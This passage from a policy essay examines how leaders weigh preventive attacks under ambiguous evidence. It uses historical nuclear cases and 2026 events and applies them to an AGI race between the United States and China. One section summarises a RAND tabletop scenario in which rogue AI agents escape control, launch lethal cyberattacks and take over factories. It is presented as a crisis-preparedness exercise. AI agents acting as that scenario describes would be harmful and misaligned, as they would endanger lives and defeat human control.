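Ambiguity about attacking contributed to this restraint, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Kennedy faced at least as much of it and was keener to act. By September 1964 the government considered the threat less serious. Johnson was also campaigning for election as the candidate of peace and wanted to keep China out of the war in Vietnam. The two presidents may also have differed less than it seems. When General Chiang Ching-kuo of Taiwan proposed a raid in September 1963, Kennedy asked whether planes carrying 300 to 500 men as far as Baotou wouldn't be shot down. He died eleven months before the Chinese test, so nobody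 knows what he would have decided.

### Iraq, 2002–03

The invasion of Iraq is the usual example of a government acting on a worst-case scenario. Ron Suskind reports in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) that in November 2001 CIA officials told Vice-President Cheney about Pakistani nuclear scientists who had met Osama bin Laden. Cheney answered that if there was even a 1 per cent chance that they were helping al-Qaeda get a bomb, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response".

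Cheney's rule makes probability neglect a policy by treating a 1 per cent chance as a certainty. None of the decision rules described earlier does this. In the sabotage example, a maxmin leader who was sure that the chance of domination was no higher than 1 per cent would expect to lose at most 1 unit by waiting, and would not give up 15 to prevent it. Cheney's rule would count the same threat as a loss of 100 units.

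But Cheney's reported remark was about terrorists in Pakistan and Afghanistan. Suskind argues that the doctrine later shaped the case against Iraq, but officials didn't need it if they already believed that Iraq had the weapons. In August 2002 Cheney said in a speech that there was "no doubt that Saddam Hussein now has weapons of mass destruction". That October the American intelligence agencies expressed high confidence that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes, though the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear one. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, found no stockpiles.

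A government seeking support for a war has reason to exaggerate in public, so its preparations are better evidence of what it believes. American commanders sent their troops into Iraq with protective suits against chemical attack and brought specialist teams to find the weapons. In his memoir *Decision Points* (2010), President Bush describes his shock and anger when they found none. The political scientist Robert Jervis (2006) concluded that the intelligence agencies' inferences were mostly reasonable but were stated with far too much certainty. This evidence better fits leaders who were wrongly certain that Iraq had the weapons than leaders who deliberately chose to act on a 1 per cent chance.

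Officials had less reason to be sure what Saddam would do with such weapons. The same intelligence estimate gave only low confidence to its judgements about whether he would share them with al-Qaeda. The government was sure about the weapons and seems to have assumed the worst about their use. Bush warned in October 2002 that the United States could not wait for final proof, which might come as a mushroom cloud. A leader could treat a rival's AGI the same way, by taking its arrival as settled and assuming that it would bring domination.

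The Bush administration's leaders were much less pessimistic about invading Iraq than about leaving Saddam Hussein in power. In January 2003 the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates the intelligence agencies' joint assessments, warned that Iraq after Saddam would be deeply divided, with a significant chance of violence between domestic groups. Vice President Cheney said on television that March that Iraqis would greet American troops as liberators. A leader who applied the maxmin rule to both options would have had to compare the worst outcome of invading with the worst outcome of leaving Saddam in place, and there is little sign that anyone made that comparison.

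The default also changed during these months. In the summer of 2002 it was containment through sanctions and air patrols. By March 2003 the United States had a large invasion force in the Gulf, and calling off the invasion would have required a decision. Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the UN Security Council on 7 March that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later. If leaders were following the inertia rule with attack as the default, his report would probably not have been enough to stop it.

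### A model of attacking on weak evidence

A government can attack on weak evidence without being certain and without any particular attitude to ambiguity. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) explains how, using a model in which a weaker state decides whether to build up its arms and a stronger state decides whether to attack before the build-up takes effect. The outcome depends on how far the new arms would shift the balance of power, how great the losses from a preventive war would be, and how good the stronger state's information is.

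If war would harm the stronger state more than the shift in power would, it won't attack. If war would harm it less and it can detect any arming, there is peace, because the weaker state knows it would be attacked if it armed. But when arming can go undetected, the weaker state may try to finish a weapon before its rival finds out. The stronger state knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

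A simplified version with invented numbers shows the logic. Suppose a finished weapon is worth 50 units to the weaker state, the programme costs 5, and an attack would cost it 100. The stronger state detects a programme with probability *d* and always destroys what it detects. If it never attacks without evidence, then

gain from starting a programme = 50 × (1 − *d*) − 100 × *d* − 5 = 45 − 150*d*

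This is negative when *d* is above 30 per cent. Detection does not have to be reliable to keep the peace, because the weaker state loses so much if it is caught.

Below 30 per cent, the stronger state can no longer assume that an absence of evidence means an absence of weapons. If the losses are the same as in the earlier sabotage example, 100 units from a hidden programme and 15 from a preventive war, it attacks when *h*, the remaining chance of a hidden programme, is above 15 per cent. The weaker state would gain nothing from a programme if an attack were certain, so it would not start one, but it would always start one if the stronger state were certain not to attack. In equilibrium, therefore, the weaker state sometimes starts a programme and the stronger state sometimes attacks without evidence. At that point *h* is exactly 15 per cent, so 85 of every 100 such attacks hit a state that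 has no programme.

If war cost 40 units instead, the figure would be 60 of every 100. Debs and Monteiro reach the same general conclusion, that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to be fought against a state that is not arming.

The Iraq war is an example of preventive attack under poor evidence. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American leaders thought Iraqi weapons of mass destruction would be extremely dangerous, and they expected to defeat Iraq's army easily. Information was poor because UN inspectors had been absent from 1998 until late 2002 and Saddam Hussein had a long record of deceiving them. He also wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons. Under these conditions, even an official with serious doubts could have favoured war.

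The model's states know the relevant probabilities, so they face risk rather than ambiguity. The invasion of Iraq is therefore weak evidence that a dislike of unknown odds provokes attacks. The model also does not describe American officials' thinking very well, since they apparently put *h* close to 100 per cent. It explains why the war might have happened even if they had been more careful.

Most models of preventive war assume that states know how power will shift. *Peaceful Uncertainty* finds that when states must instead estimate the shift from past and present capabilities, the danger of war remains but is smaller than those models predict. A leader who suspects a rival of secretly arming can therefore be led to attack by that suspicion, or held back by doubt about how much the rival's arms would matter. A leader worried about AGI has both doubts. Debs and Monteiro's result is more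 worrying for covert sabotage than for bombing, because a leader who expects to lose little from sabotage needs little suspicion to order it.

### Syria, 2007

In 2007, Israeli Prime Minister Ehud Olmert and President Bush saw the same evidence about the same target and decided differently, which is rare. Israel had obtained photographs from inside a building at al-Kibar in the Syrian desert, which showed what looked like a nearly finished reactor of a North Korean type suited to making plutonium. Israel shared the photographs with the United States, and Olmert asked Bush to bomb the building.

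According to *Decision Points*, the American agencies had high confidence that the building held a reactor but low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme. Bush told Olmert that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country "unless my intelligence agencies stand up and say it's a weapons program". He proposed to expose the reactor and demand that Syria dismantle it, with the threat of force in reserve. Olmert called the plan very disturbing. Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on 6 September, and in 2011 the IAEA concluded that it had very likely been a reactor.

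A weapons programme was probable, but confidence was "low" because the evidence lacked what Keynes called weight. Michael Hayden, who ran the CIA at the time, explained in 2011 that his analysts could think of no other use for the reactor but had found no plant for extracting the plutonium and no work on a warhead.

This makes Bush's decision one of the clearest signs in these cases that ambiguity itself affected a leader. Ambiguity about the threat made him less willing to attack, whereas it would make a maxmin leader more willing. His reasoning is closer to the inertia rule, under which doubtful evidence is a reason to keep the default. It also resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a government needs reasons it can justify to others. Bush spoke of what he could justify, and after Iraq another attack based on disputed intelligence would have been very hard for him to defend.

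Olmert didn't necessarily have a different attitude to ambiguity, because his situation differed in several other ways:

- **Stakes.** Syria borders Israel, and Olmert described the threat as existential. The United States was much less exposed to a Syrian bomb.
- **The cost of attacking.** The United States had more than 150,000 troops next door in Iraq. Israel also feared retaliation, but it could keep silent about a small raid so that President Assad could avoid responding without public humiliation.
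- **Time.** Once the reactor was running, bombing it could spread radioactive material, so Olmert had a deadline that his own plan could not ignore.
- **Who else might act.** Elliott Abrams, then on Bush's staff, recalled in 2013 that Olmert told Bush that Israel would act if the United States did not.

The last difference could have produced opposite decisions even if the two leaders had agreed on everything else. Suppose both put the chance of a Syrian bomb at 30 per cent, the loss from one at 100 units and the expected loss from attacking at 25. Olmert expects to lose 30 by waiting, so he attacks. If Bush sees a 60 per cent chance that Israel will destroy the reactor anyway, he expects to lose only 0.4 × 30 = 12 by waiting, so he waits. Best-guess probabilities are enough to explain both choices, without assuming that either leader dislikes ambiguity.

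The comparison is still the closest available, though it is not a controlled experiment. It shows that two governments can agree on most of the facts and ask different questions about them. Bush wanted to know whether the agencies could establish that there was a weapons programme, so missing evidence counted against an attack. Olmert wanted to know whether Israel could live with the reactor, and missing evidence hardly mattered to that question.

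### What leaders believed before they saw the evidence

Leaders may choose such questions because of convictions they held long before the crisis. In *All Options on the Table*, Whitlark (2021) argues that leaders' beliefs explain when states choose preventive force against nuclear programmes better than institutions or the distribution of power do. According to a review of her earlier article, published by ISSF, an online forum for security scholars, leaders enter office with views about how dangerous the spread of nuclear weapons is and how stable nuclear deterrence is. Those who are pessimistic consider force, while others facing much the same threat may never seriously discuss it.

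Her American cases include Kennedy, who came to office alarmed about the spread of nuclear weapons, and Lyndon Johnson, who was less alarmed. On this account, Robert Johnson's studies mainly gave a less worried president arguments he was ready to accept, rather than changing minds across the government. Bundy's reaction supports the idea that such arguments mainly persuade people who are already receptive. He was still attracted to preventive action, and he and a colleague complained that a summary of the studies "defused the issue too much".

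Whitlark extends the argument to Israel. She told Georgia Tech, her university, that Israeli prime ministers have such wide latitude over preventive force that their own beliefs strongly influence the decision. This fits Olmert, though he also inherited a policy from Menachem Begin, who bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and announced that Israel would not let its enemies acquire weapons of mass destruction.

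Leaders' prior beliefs should matter most where the evidence is weakest, because someone with few facts will probably start from what they already thought. Prior beliefs are also easier to check than attitudes to ambiguity, because researchers can look up what leaders said before they took office. A candidate's early speeches about AI might predict a future decision better than the intelligence they later receive.

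Leaders' beliefs cannot explain every decision, though. Bush invaded Iraq but declined to bomb Syria four years later. His view of nuclear proliferation may not have changed much, but by then the reputation of his intelligence agencies had collapsed and his army was tied down.

### Iran since June 2025

Inspectors had measured much of Iran's programme, so it was better understood than the others in that respect. The IAEA estimated that before the attacks of June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, fairly close to the 90 per cent used in weapons, according to the Indian news site Metro Vaartha (2026). The main unknown was what Iran's leaders intended to do with the uranium.

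In March 2025 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told Congress that American agencies judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not authorised one. She also said that Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons. When Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Iran could have a weapon within a year and perhaps within months. A few days later, when reporters reminded President Trump of Gabbard's testimony, he said he did not care what she had said and that Iran had been very close to a bomb. American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June.

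Both assessments could have been true, since Iran could have been close to being able to build a bomb without having decided to do so. Gabbard herself later said that Iran could build one within weeks or months if it chose. Netanyahu and Trump treated the capability as the threat, much as Olmert had treated the reactor. Neither expressed much doubt in public, so their decisions seem to have come more from confidence, or a low tolerance for the capability, than from uncertainty about the odds.

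The consequences of attacking had also become less uncertain. During 2024 Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, and damaged Iran's air defences. By the time Trump ordered American air strikes, Israel had been bombing Iran for more than a week without suffering the kind of retaliation many had feared. In the earlier sabotage example, a maxmin leader who had been waiting attacked when analysts narrowed the range for escalation. Something similar may have happened here, although a leader relying on a best guess would also have found the attack more attractive.

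Israel's attack on Iran made the threat harder to measure. Iran had told the IAEA about an underground enrichment site at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to visit on 13 June, but the Israeli bombing began that day and the visit never took place. An Arabic i24NEWS report (2026) quotes an IAEA report in which the agency admits not knowing exactly where the site is or whether it contains nuclear material. By November 2026 the agency still could not confirm where the enriched uranium was, though its director general, Rafael Grossi, had said in June that most assessments placed it near Isfahan.

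Officials disagreed about the damage from the start. Trump said the strikes had obliterated the sites. An early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency suggested a delay of only months, while the director of the CIA said rebuilding would take years. A second, much longer war began on 28 February 2026. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported in August that key sites were badly damaged but that Iran might still have enough material, if processed further, for up to ten bombs. The following month, Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) described new alarm about a site at Pickaxe Mountain, which Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike.

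In October Vice-President JD Vance said that Iran must make a "meaningful" cut in its enrichment capacity to end the war. Murphy (2026) notes in *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* that his exact meaning was unclear. Such a demand is hard to meet or verify when inspectors cannot see what capacity is left. Trump's threats of further attacks are meant to end this ambiguity but help to prolong it, because Iran has told the IAEA that it cannot discuss inspections while he makes them.

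Attacks can also change what the target wants. i24NEWS reports that Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said on 31 October that Iran was considering whether to keep its long-standing ban on nuclear weapons if hostilities resumed. He said it had not decided, and he may have been bargaining, since talks with the United States were under way in Qatar. Any estimate of an attack's consequences should still include the possibility that it will lead the target to make the decision it was meant to prevent.

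American policy in November was more cautious than in the summer of 2025. Yeni Şafak's *Iran retains an estimated 1,500-2,500 missiles, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that Washington was relying on sanctions and a blockade instead of another major offensive. American agencies had low confidence in their estimate of Iran's missiles because they could not tell how many were ready to launch. Gulf allies feared retaliation and advised against renewed fighting, while Israel wanted more strikes. The United States may now be restrained by the unknown consequences of attacking, but also by the burden of a long war, and the available evidence does not show which matters more.

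An attack on an AI programme could have a similar effect. Inspectors who count computer chips would probably lose access after the first strike, so a leader who attacked because the threat was unclear would then know even less about it.

### How far four cases can be trusted

These cases are famous because leaders attacked or came close to it. When a leader dismissed a threat without calling a meeting, historians have little to study, so the record probably makes governments look readier to consider force than they usually are. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps (2010) reduced this problem by assembling the known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked or considered attacking nuclear facilities. They found that a state was more likely to do either if it had fought the target before, if the target was highly autocratic, or if the two states' foreign policies diverged. Because these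 factors reflect hostility, they cannot be used to tell how leaders responded to the quality of the evidence.

The sources also differ in quality. The Chinese case rests mainly on papers that officials wrote for colleagues at the time, though some are still secret. Much of the Syrian case comes from memoirs and interviews, and Bush had a motive to show that he had learned from Iraq, while Olmert had a success to defend. For Iran, most of the evidence is public statements by governments that are still at war, and the private deliberations may look quite different when records of them become available.

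The most important difference between these cases and AGI is that none of the four targets had nuclear weapons. The attacker might expect missiles, terrorism or a regional war, but the target could not destroy its cities. The United States and China can destroy each other's cities. In 1969, when China had a small nuclear arsenal, Soviet officials asked foreign diplomats how their governments would react to an attack on Chinese nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union did not attack. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that leaders would be less willing to bomb the data centres of a nuclear power than the cases of Iraq, Syria and Iran imply.

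Covert sabotage has a closer precedent in Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2009. Journalists and experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never officially admitted responsibility. Iran replaced the machines and did not go to war. A leader who studied that operation might conclude that sabotage is fairly safe, although Iran in 2009 had far fewer ways to hurt the United States than China has now.

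## What officials have done about AGI, in exercises and in office

No government is publicly known to have had to decide whether to attack a rival to stop it from building AGI. Researchers have instead put officials and analysts into imagined AI crises and recorded what they recommended. Much of this work comes from RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises. Rich Girven of RAND wrote that his team had run 52 sessions in about a year, each using one of nine scenarios. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, which organises the exercises, now claims to have run hundreds.

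### How the exercises work

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise in which 10 to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and participants assume that politics and technology have otherwise changed little.

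In the first turn, an expert briefs the group on intelligence reports and public information. The participants discuss what the crisis means, consider options that their imaginary staffs have prepared, and recommend to the president how to respond. In the second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they respond again. They then look back at their first decisions.

RAND chose this format because it expects AGI policy to develop mainly through crises. Smith and colleagues argue that AGI's possible effects are so large and uncertain that the US government is unlikely to deal with most of them in advance. Girven describes the goal as preparedness, not prediction. The exercises are therefore more reliable evidence of how people reason about unknown odds than of what a real president would do.

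### A Chinese programme and an American claim

The scenario closest to the question of preventive attack is a race to AGI, and Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on six runs of it in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend US$200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

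Participants had to judge whether each claim was believable. A 12-month Chinese target might be realistic or a boast, and a company that wants public money has a motive to exaggerate.

Their recommendations depended heavily on what they believed AGI would do. Those who thought it would give its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about AI's dangers to humanity wanted to hold back China's progress or speed up America's. Others worried more about the dangers and would have given up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

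People in the same session heard the same briefing, so its ambiguity cannot explain why they disagreed. Their beliefs about AGI are a better explanation, much as the presidents Whitlark studied reacted to nuclear programmes according to views they already held. But the published findings don't show whether participants' beliefs came before their policy preferences. A participant who already wanted to confront China might adopt the belief in a first-mover advantage because it supports that policy. "More aggressive" does not necessarily mean an attack, since many of the proposals were about helping American companies with investment, energy and data.

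The participants even disagreed about how much time they had, because they defined AGI differently. Someone who thinks of AGI as a very capable office worker may think there are years to respond, while someone who thinks of it as a system that rapidly improves itself may think there are only weeks. Some of the apparent ambiguity about the threat may therefore be disagreement about what "AGI" means, which advisers could resolve without gathering more intelligence on the threat.

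Participants also wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI brings a lasting advantage. Such an assessment could change a leader's decision. In the earlier sabotage example without escalation, the maxmin leader attacked because the chance of domination might be as high as 40 per cent (0.8 × 0.5). If analysts could show that the chance of AGI bringing a decisive advantage was at most 15 per cent instead of 50, the highest chance of domination would fall to 12 per cent (0.8 × 0.15). Waiting would then lose at most 12 units and attacking would lose 15, so the leader would wait. If the leader learned only that the rival was very likely to build AGI first, the highest chance of domination would stay at 40 per cent and the leader would still attack.

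### Responding before anyone knows who attacked

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, participants had to respond to an attack without knowing who was behind it. Smith and colleagues ran the exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. The scenario begins with a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, which kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. A week later, investigators establish that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

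In the first turn, the participants' preferred response depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Response that participants favoured | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | opponent |
| Terrorists | build a broad international coalition | useful partner |
| A rogue AI agent | lock down networks quickly before it spreads | essential partner |

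These responses were hard to combine. A government that was mobilising forces against China could hardly ask China to help contain a rogue AI at the same time. Participants in every run therefore wanted the government to get better at tracing AI-enabled attacks. They also looked for "no-regret" responses that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be infected, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots.

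An invented example shows why a leader who doesn't know who attacked might delay. Suppose the only suspects are China and a rogue AI. The leader can mobilise against China, cooperate with China, or postpone that choice and only strengthen defences. The table gives the loss from each option.

| Response | China was responsible | A rogue AI was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilise against China | 20 | 80 |
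| Cooperate with China | 90 | 20 |
| Strengthen defences and postpone | 45 | 45 |

If *c* is the chance that China was responsible, then

loss from mobilising = 80 − 60*c*

loss from cooperating = 20 + 70*c*

loss from postponing = 45

A leader whose best guess is 70 per cent expects to lose 38 units by mobilising, and mobilises at once. If the advisers' estimates run from 20 to 80 per cent, a maxmin leader compares the worst expected loss from each option. That loss is 68 units for mobilising, 76 for cooperating and 45 for postponing, so the leader postpones. Strengthening defences appeals to this leader because its result does not depend on the question that nobody can answer.

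The participants also worried about whether more attacks were coming. They said this uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive responses and towards steps to prevent another attack, even disruptive ones, whereas doubt about who was responsible had favoured waiting. In the same example, if the loss from postponing could be as high as 75 because the attackers might strike again, the maxmin leader mobilises, since mobilising's worst-case loss of 68 is now the smallest of the three. This fits the earlier conclusion that ambiguity's effect depends on which option it makes look worse.

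In the second turn, participants in all four runs wanted to attack the rogue agents but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. They still didn't know the agents' motives and asked for help understanding them and communicating with the agents, but this ambiguity did not stop them from wanting to use force. By then, however, the agents had killed people and were still spreading, so an attack would have been self-defence. A leader deciding whether to sabotage a rival's unfinished AGI would not have been attacked, and might well hesitate longer.

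Other cyber exercises support the finding about delay. According to an account on The Republic of Agora (2025), greater doubt about whether a government was behind an attack led to slower and more tentative responses. One speaker said, "We need to stall for time, yet take forceful action." Attackers choose cyber operations partly to cause this confusion, according to the same account. A state planning to sabotage a rival's data centres might therefore expect the rival's doubts to delay any retaliation, which would make the sabotage more tempting.

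### European officials and a national champion

American participants mostly imagined threats from outside. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, asked senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France to deal with a threat their own government had helped to create. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played members of a cabinet. Criminals were carrying out large numbers of cyberattacks with FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer the state had funded and publicly backed. In the second turn, another company released an equally capable "open-weight" model, which anyone can download and run, with few safeguards, so pressure on a single developer would no longer solve the problem.

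The officials had no clear threshold for when a series of attacks becomes a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they faced instead of responding to it. They also could not independently assess the model and had to rely on what its developer told them. Acting against the company would have meant admitting a failure and accepting political and economic damage.

Two of these problems have little to do with ambiguity aversion. A minister who didn't mind unknown odds would still hesitate to damage a company the government had promoted, and any cabinet would act more slowly without a threshold. An observer who saw only the delay could easily mistake it for ambiguity aversion.

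Participants wanted governments to agree on thresholds in advance. A government would then respond once events crossed a threshold unless somebody made the case for waiting, instead of doing nothing until somebody made the case for acting. Under the inertia rule, this change of default alone could reverse the decision. It would help against criminals, but a threshold for attacking a rival's AGI programme would be more dangerous, because a false report could trigger the attack before anyone had considered the doubts about it.

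### Why asking for information proves little

In almost every exercise, participants asked for more information. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, report on ten sessions with 119 people. In the scenario, a virus designed with AI escaped by accident and caused a pandemic, while several states and other groups raced to obtain similar weapons. Participants' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. They disagreed about whether AI made biological threats merely worse or fundamentally different, and their recommendations depended on which view they held.

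Information is useful to anyone who might choose differently after getting it, so these requests do not necessarily show that officials dislike ambiguity. If the leader in the earlier example thinks China and a rogue AI are equally likely to be the attacker, mobilising loses 50 on average, cooperating 55 and postponing 45. If investigators could identify the attacker immediately, the leader would pick the matching response and lose 20 in either case. Knowing the answer is therefore worth 25 units to this leader, who follows Savage and has no aversion to ambiguity.

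The method also makes such requests more likely to appear in the results. RAND's research questions included what information participants wanted, and notetakers had instructions to record the issues participants struggled with and the capabilities and plans they wished for. A session in which people decided quickly could still produce a long list of information needs. To detect ambiguity aversion, researchers would have to find out what participants would give up for better information, or whether they changed their decisions when they learned how much the experts disagreed.

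### A game with opponents

In RAND's exercises, what happens next does not depend much on what participants decide, whereas in *Intelligence Rising*, a board game about the race to advanced AI, opponents respond to each other's moves. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which took almost 200 hours in total.

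Four teams usually play, two representing states such as the United States and China and two representing technology companies. In each turn, every team divides its research effort among possible AI advances and chooses up to two policy actions of any kind. Teams don't know each other's choices until a facilitator resolves all the actions at once. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), a full game takes four to five hours, and the designers find that people learn more from playing in person than online.

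Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that races tended to be destabilising and that players often reached international agreements, which came under strain. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. Teams made these agreements even though each knew that the others might be planning something in secret. In the trust dilemma described earlier, a maxmin player would refuse to hold back unless they could rule out betrayal. Some players were evidently more trusting than that, although breaking an agreement in a game harms nobody.

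The evidence is fairly weak because it comes from the reflections of three senior facilitators, not from a record of each player's beliefs and choices. The game is mainly meant to teach, and one of its aims is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. Facilitators who share that aim may remember the games that ended badly better than the ones in which little happened.

A team may also leave a rival alone because it has already used its two policy actions for the turn on something else. Real leaders have limited attention too, and a president occupied by a war may never decide what to do about a rival's AGI programme. Historians could mistake that for caution, disbelief, or a preference for the default.

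### How far exercises resemble office

None of these exercises had a control group. Smith and colleagues made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs, so even the four groups that played the same scenario had slightly different experiences. RAND says it may give future participants the ability to trace the attack quickly. If it gave that ability to randomly chosen groups, comparing their decisions with those of the other groups would show fairly directly how ambiguity about the attacker affects decisions.

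Many participants were not officials. RAND's breakdown for Robot Insurgency adds up to 50 people, of whom 17 were current or former government principals or staff and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One of the four groups had only current and former officials, while another had just one. Analysts who specialise in AI probably take AGI more seriously than the average cabinet member does.

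Participants also risked nothing. A real president who attacks China might start a nuclear war, and one who fails to act might lose office or worse. Without these pressures, people may be bolder than they would be in reality or think less hard about retaliation.

The scenarios also present the threat as real. In the Robot Insurgency exercise, an expert tells participants that AI agents are out of control, so they cannot dismiss the danger as science fiction. This removes disbelief, one of the main explanations for why real leaders do little. A story with deaths in a named city also makes the danger vivid, which may make people pay less attention to how likely it is. The exercises therefore probably make officials look readier to act than they would be in office.

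The lessons that organisers draw have a similar limit. *AI National Security Scenarios* urges governments to act immediately to assess and address the most challenging scenarios. It draws on a full-day exercise that CIGI, a Canadian think tank, held in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet. A day of discussion can show officials what a crisis would demand of them, but not how likely the crisis is.

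A real crisis might also lack a clear beginning. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) divides the race between the United States and China into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, then one is close to it, then one has it, and finally both do. CNAS warns that these phases might blur together if AGI does not arrive at a single moment that others can observe. In an exercise, participants learn from the briefing that the situation has changed. A real government might move from one phase to the next without noticing, and so never hold the meeting that the exercises simulate.

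### What governments did in 2026

By September 2026, some of the people building the most advanced AI were asking for caution. President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (Associated Press, 2026). Companies keep developing AI unless a government stops them, so his refusal to slow them down kept the default in place.

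The United States and China also agreed to talks on AI as an outcome of a summit between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). On 25 September the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China's statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

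Participants in the Robot Insurgency exercise had asked for something similar, a back channel to China that the two governments would set up before a rogue AI appeared. There is no evidence that the exercise influenced the agreement. A channel would help most if both governments were facing a rogue AI and wanted to coordinate. It would help less in deciding whom to blame for an attack, because a guilty government and an innocent one would both deny responsibility. A denial would be informative only if it came with evidence the other side could check.

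Four days later, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has no legal force. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement about internal controls and outside auditing.

The table compares these steps with a preventive attack.

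| Step | Immediate cost to the government | Can the government reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to slow AI development | very low | it can change the policy, but not undo the advances made in the meantime |
| Dialogue and incident channel | low, mainly officials' time | yes |
| Voluntary accord with companies | low, with some costs for the companies | yes |
| Preventive attack on a rival's programme | possibly war | no |

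All three steps required little of the government, and two were easy to reverse. The refusal to slow development is harder to classify, because it seems cautious in changing nothing but may have permanent consequences if rapid development is dangerous. A leader who feared the worst case would probably slow development if that case were losing control of AI, but not if it were falling behind China.

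Steps that require little sacrifice also do little to reassure a rival. Patell and Guest's "costly signals" work because a government would lose something by breaking its word, but the accord is a promise by companies about their own controls. A Chinese leader who feared American domination would learn little from it about how the United States would use AGI.

### Why no attack fits so many explanations

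As of 2026, no government is publicly known to have attacked another's AI programme to prevent AGI. At least four explanations could account for this, so it is not enough to show that ambiguity leads leaders to wait. Leaders may be averse to ambiguity, or they may not believe in AGI. They may expect terrible retaliation from a nuclear-armed rival. They may also want to avoid a conflict that would disrupt the trade, investment and chip supplies on which their own companies depend.

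Deterrence differs from ambiguity aversion because it works even when the odds are known. A leader who was certain that bombing Chinese data centres carried a 20 per cent chance of nuclear war would face no ambiguity, but would still have a strong reason not to bomb them.

The absence of an attack does little to show which of the four explanations is the main one. Suppose an observer at the start of 2026 gave each a 25 per cent chance of being the main one. Suppose too that the chance of a year without an attack was 98 per cent under ambiguity aversion, 99 under disbelief, 97 under deterrence and 98 under commercial interest. After such a year, the observer would multiply each 25 per cent by the matching chance and rescale the results to add up to 100. No explanation's probability would change by more than 0.3 of a percentage point.

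A year without an attack is also only weak evidence against the opposing argument, that leaders act on the worst case. Suppose another observer thought it equally likely that leaders act on the worst case or hold back, and put the chance of an attack in 2026 at 20 per cent if they act on the worst case and 2 per cent if they hold back. After a year without an attack, the probability that leaders act on the worst case falls only from 50 to about 45 per cent. Settling the matter would take many more peaceful years in which a rival seemed close to AGI.

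The United States fought a long war with Iran during 2026, partly over Iran's nuclear programme, so a general dislike of unclear consequences cannot fully explain American restraint over AI. China, unlike Iran, has nuclear weapons, which supports deterrence as an explanation. But American leaders had also believed for decades that an Iranian bomb would be dangerous, so disbelief about AGI is another possible reason for the difference.

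Commercial interest explains why Trump refused to slow development at home better than it explains why he did not sabotage Chinese programmes. Slowing development would have directly hurt American companies, while sabotage might have helped them, at least if it stayed secret. The European officials' reluctance to act against their fictional national champion suggests that such interests can matter a good deal.

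Spending on resilience would be better evidence than statements, because leaders who do not believe in AGI have little reason to pay for it. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, recommends resilience measures for the commercial networks that support military mobilisation, including backups that nobody can alter and manual procedures for when systems fail. But spending on cyber defences would not prove that governments were thinking about AGI, because they also have ordinary reasons to defend themselves against hackers.

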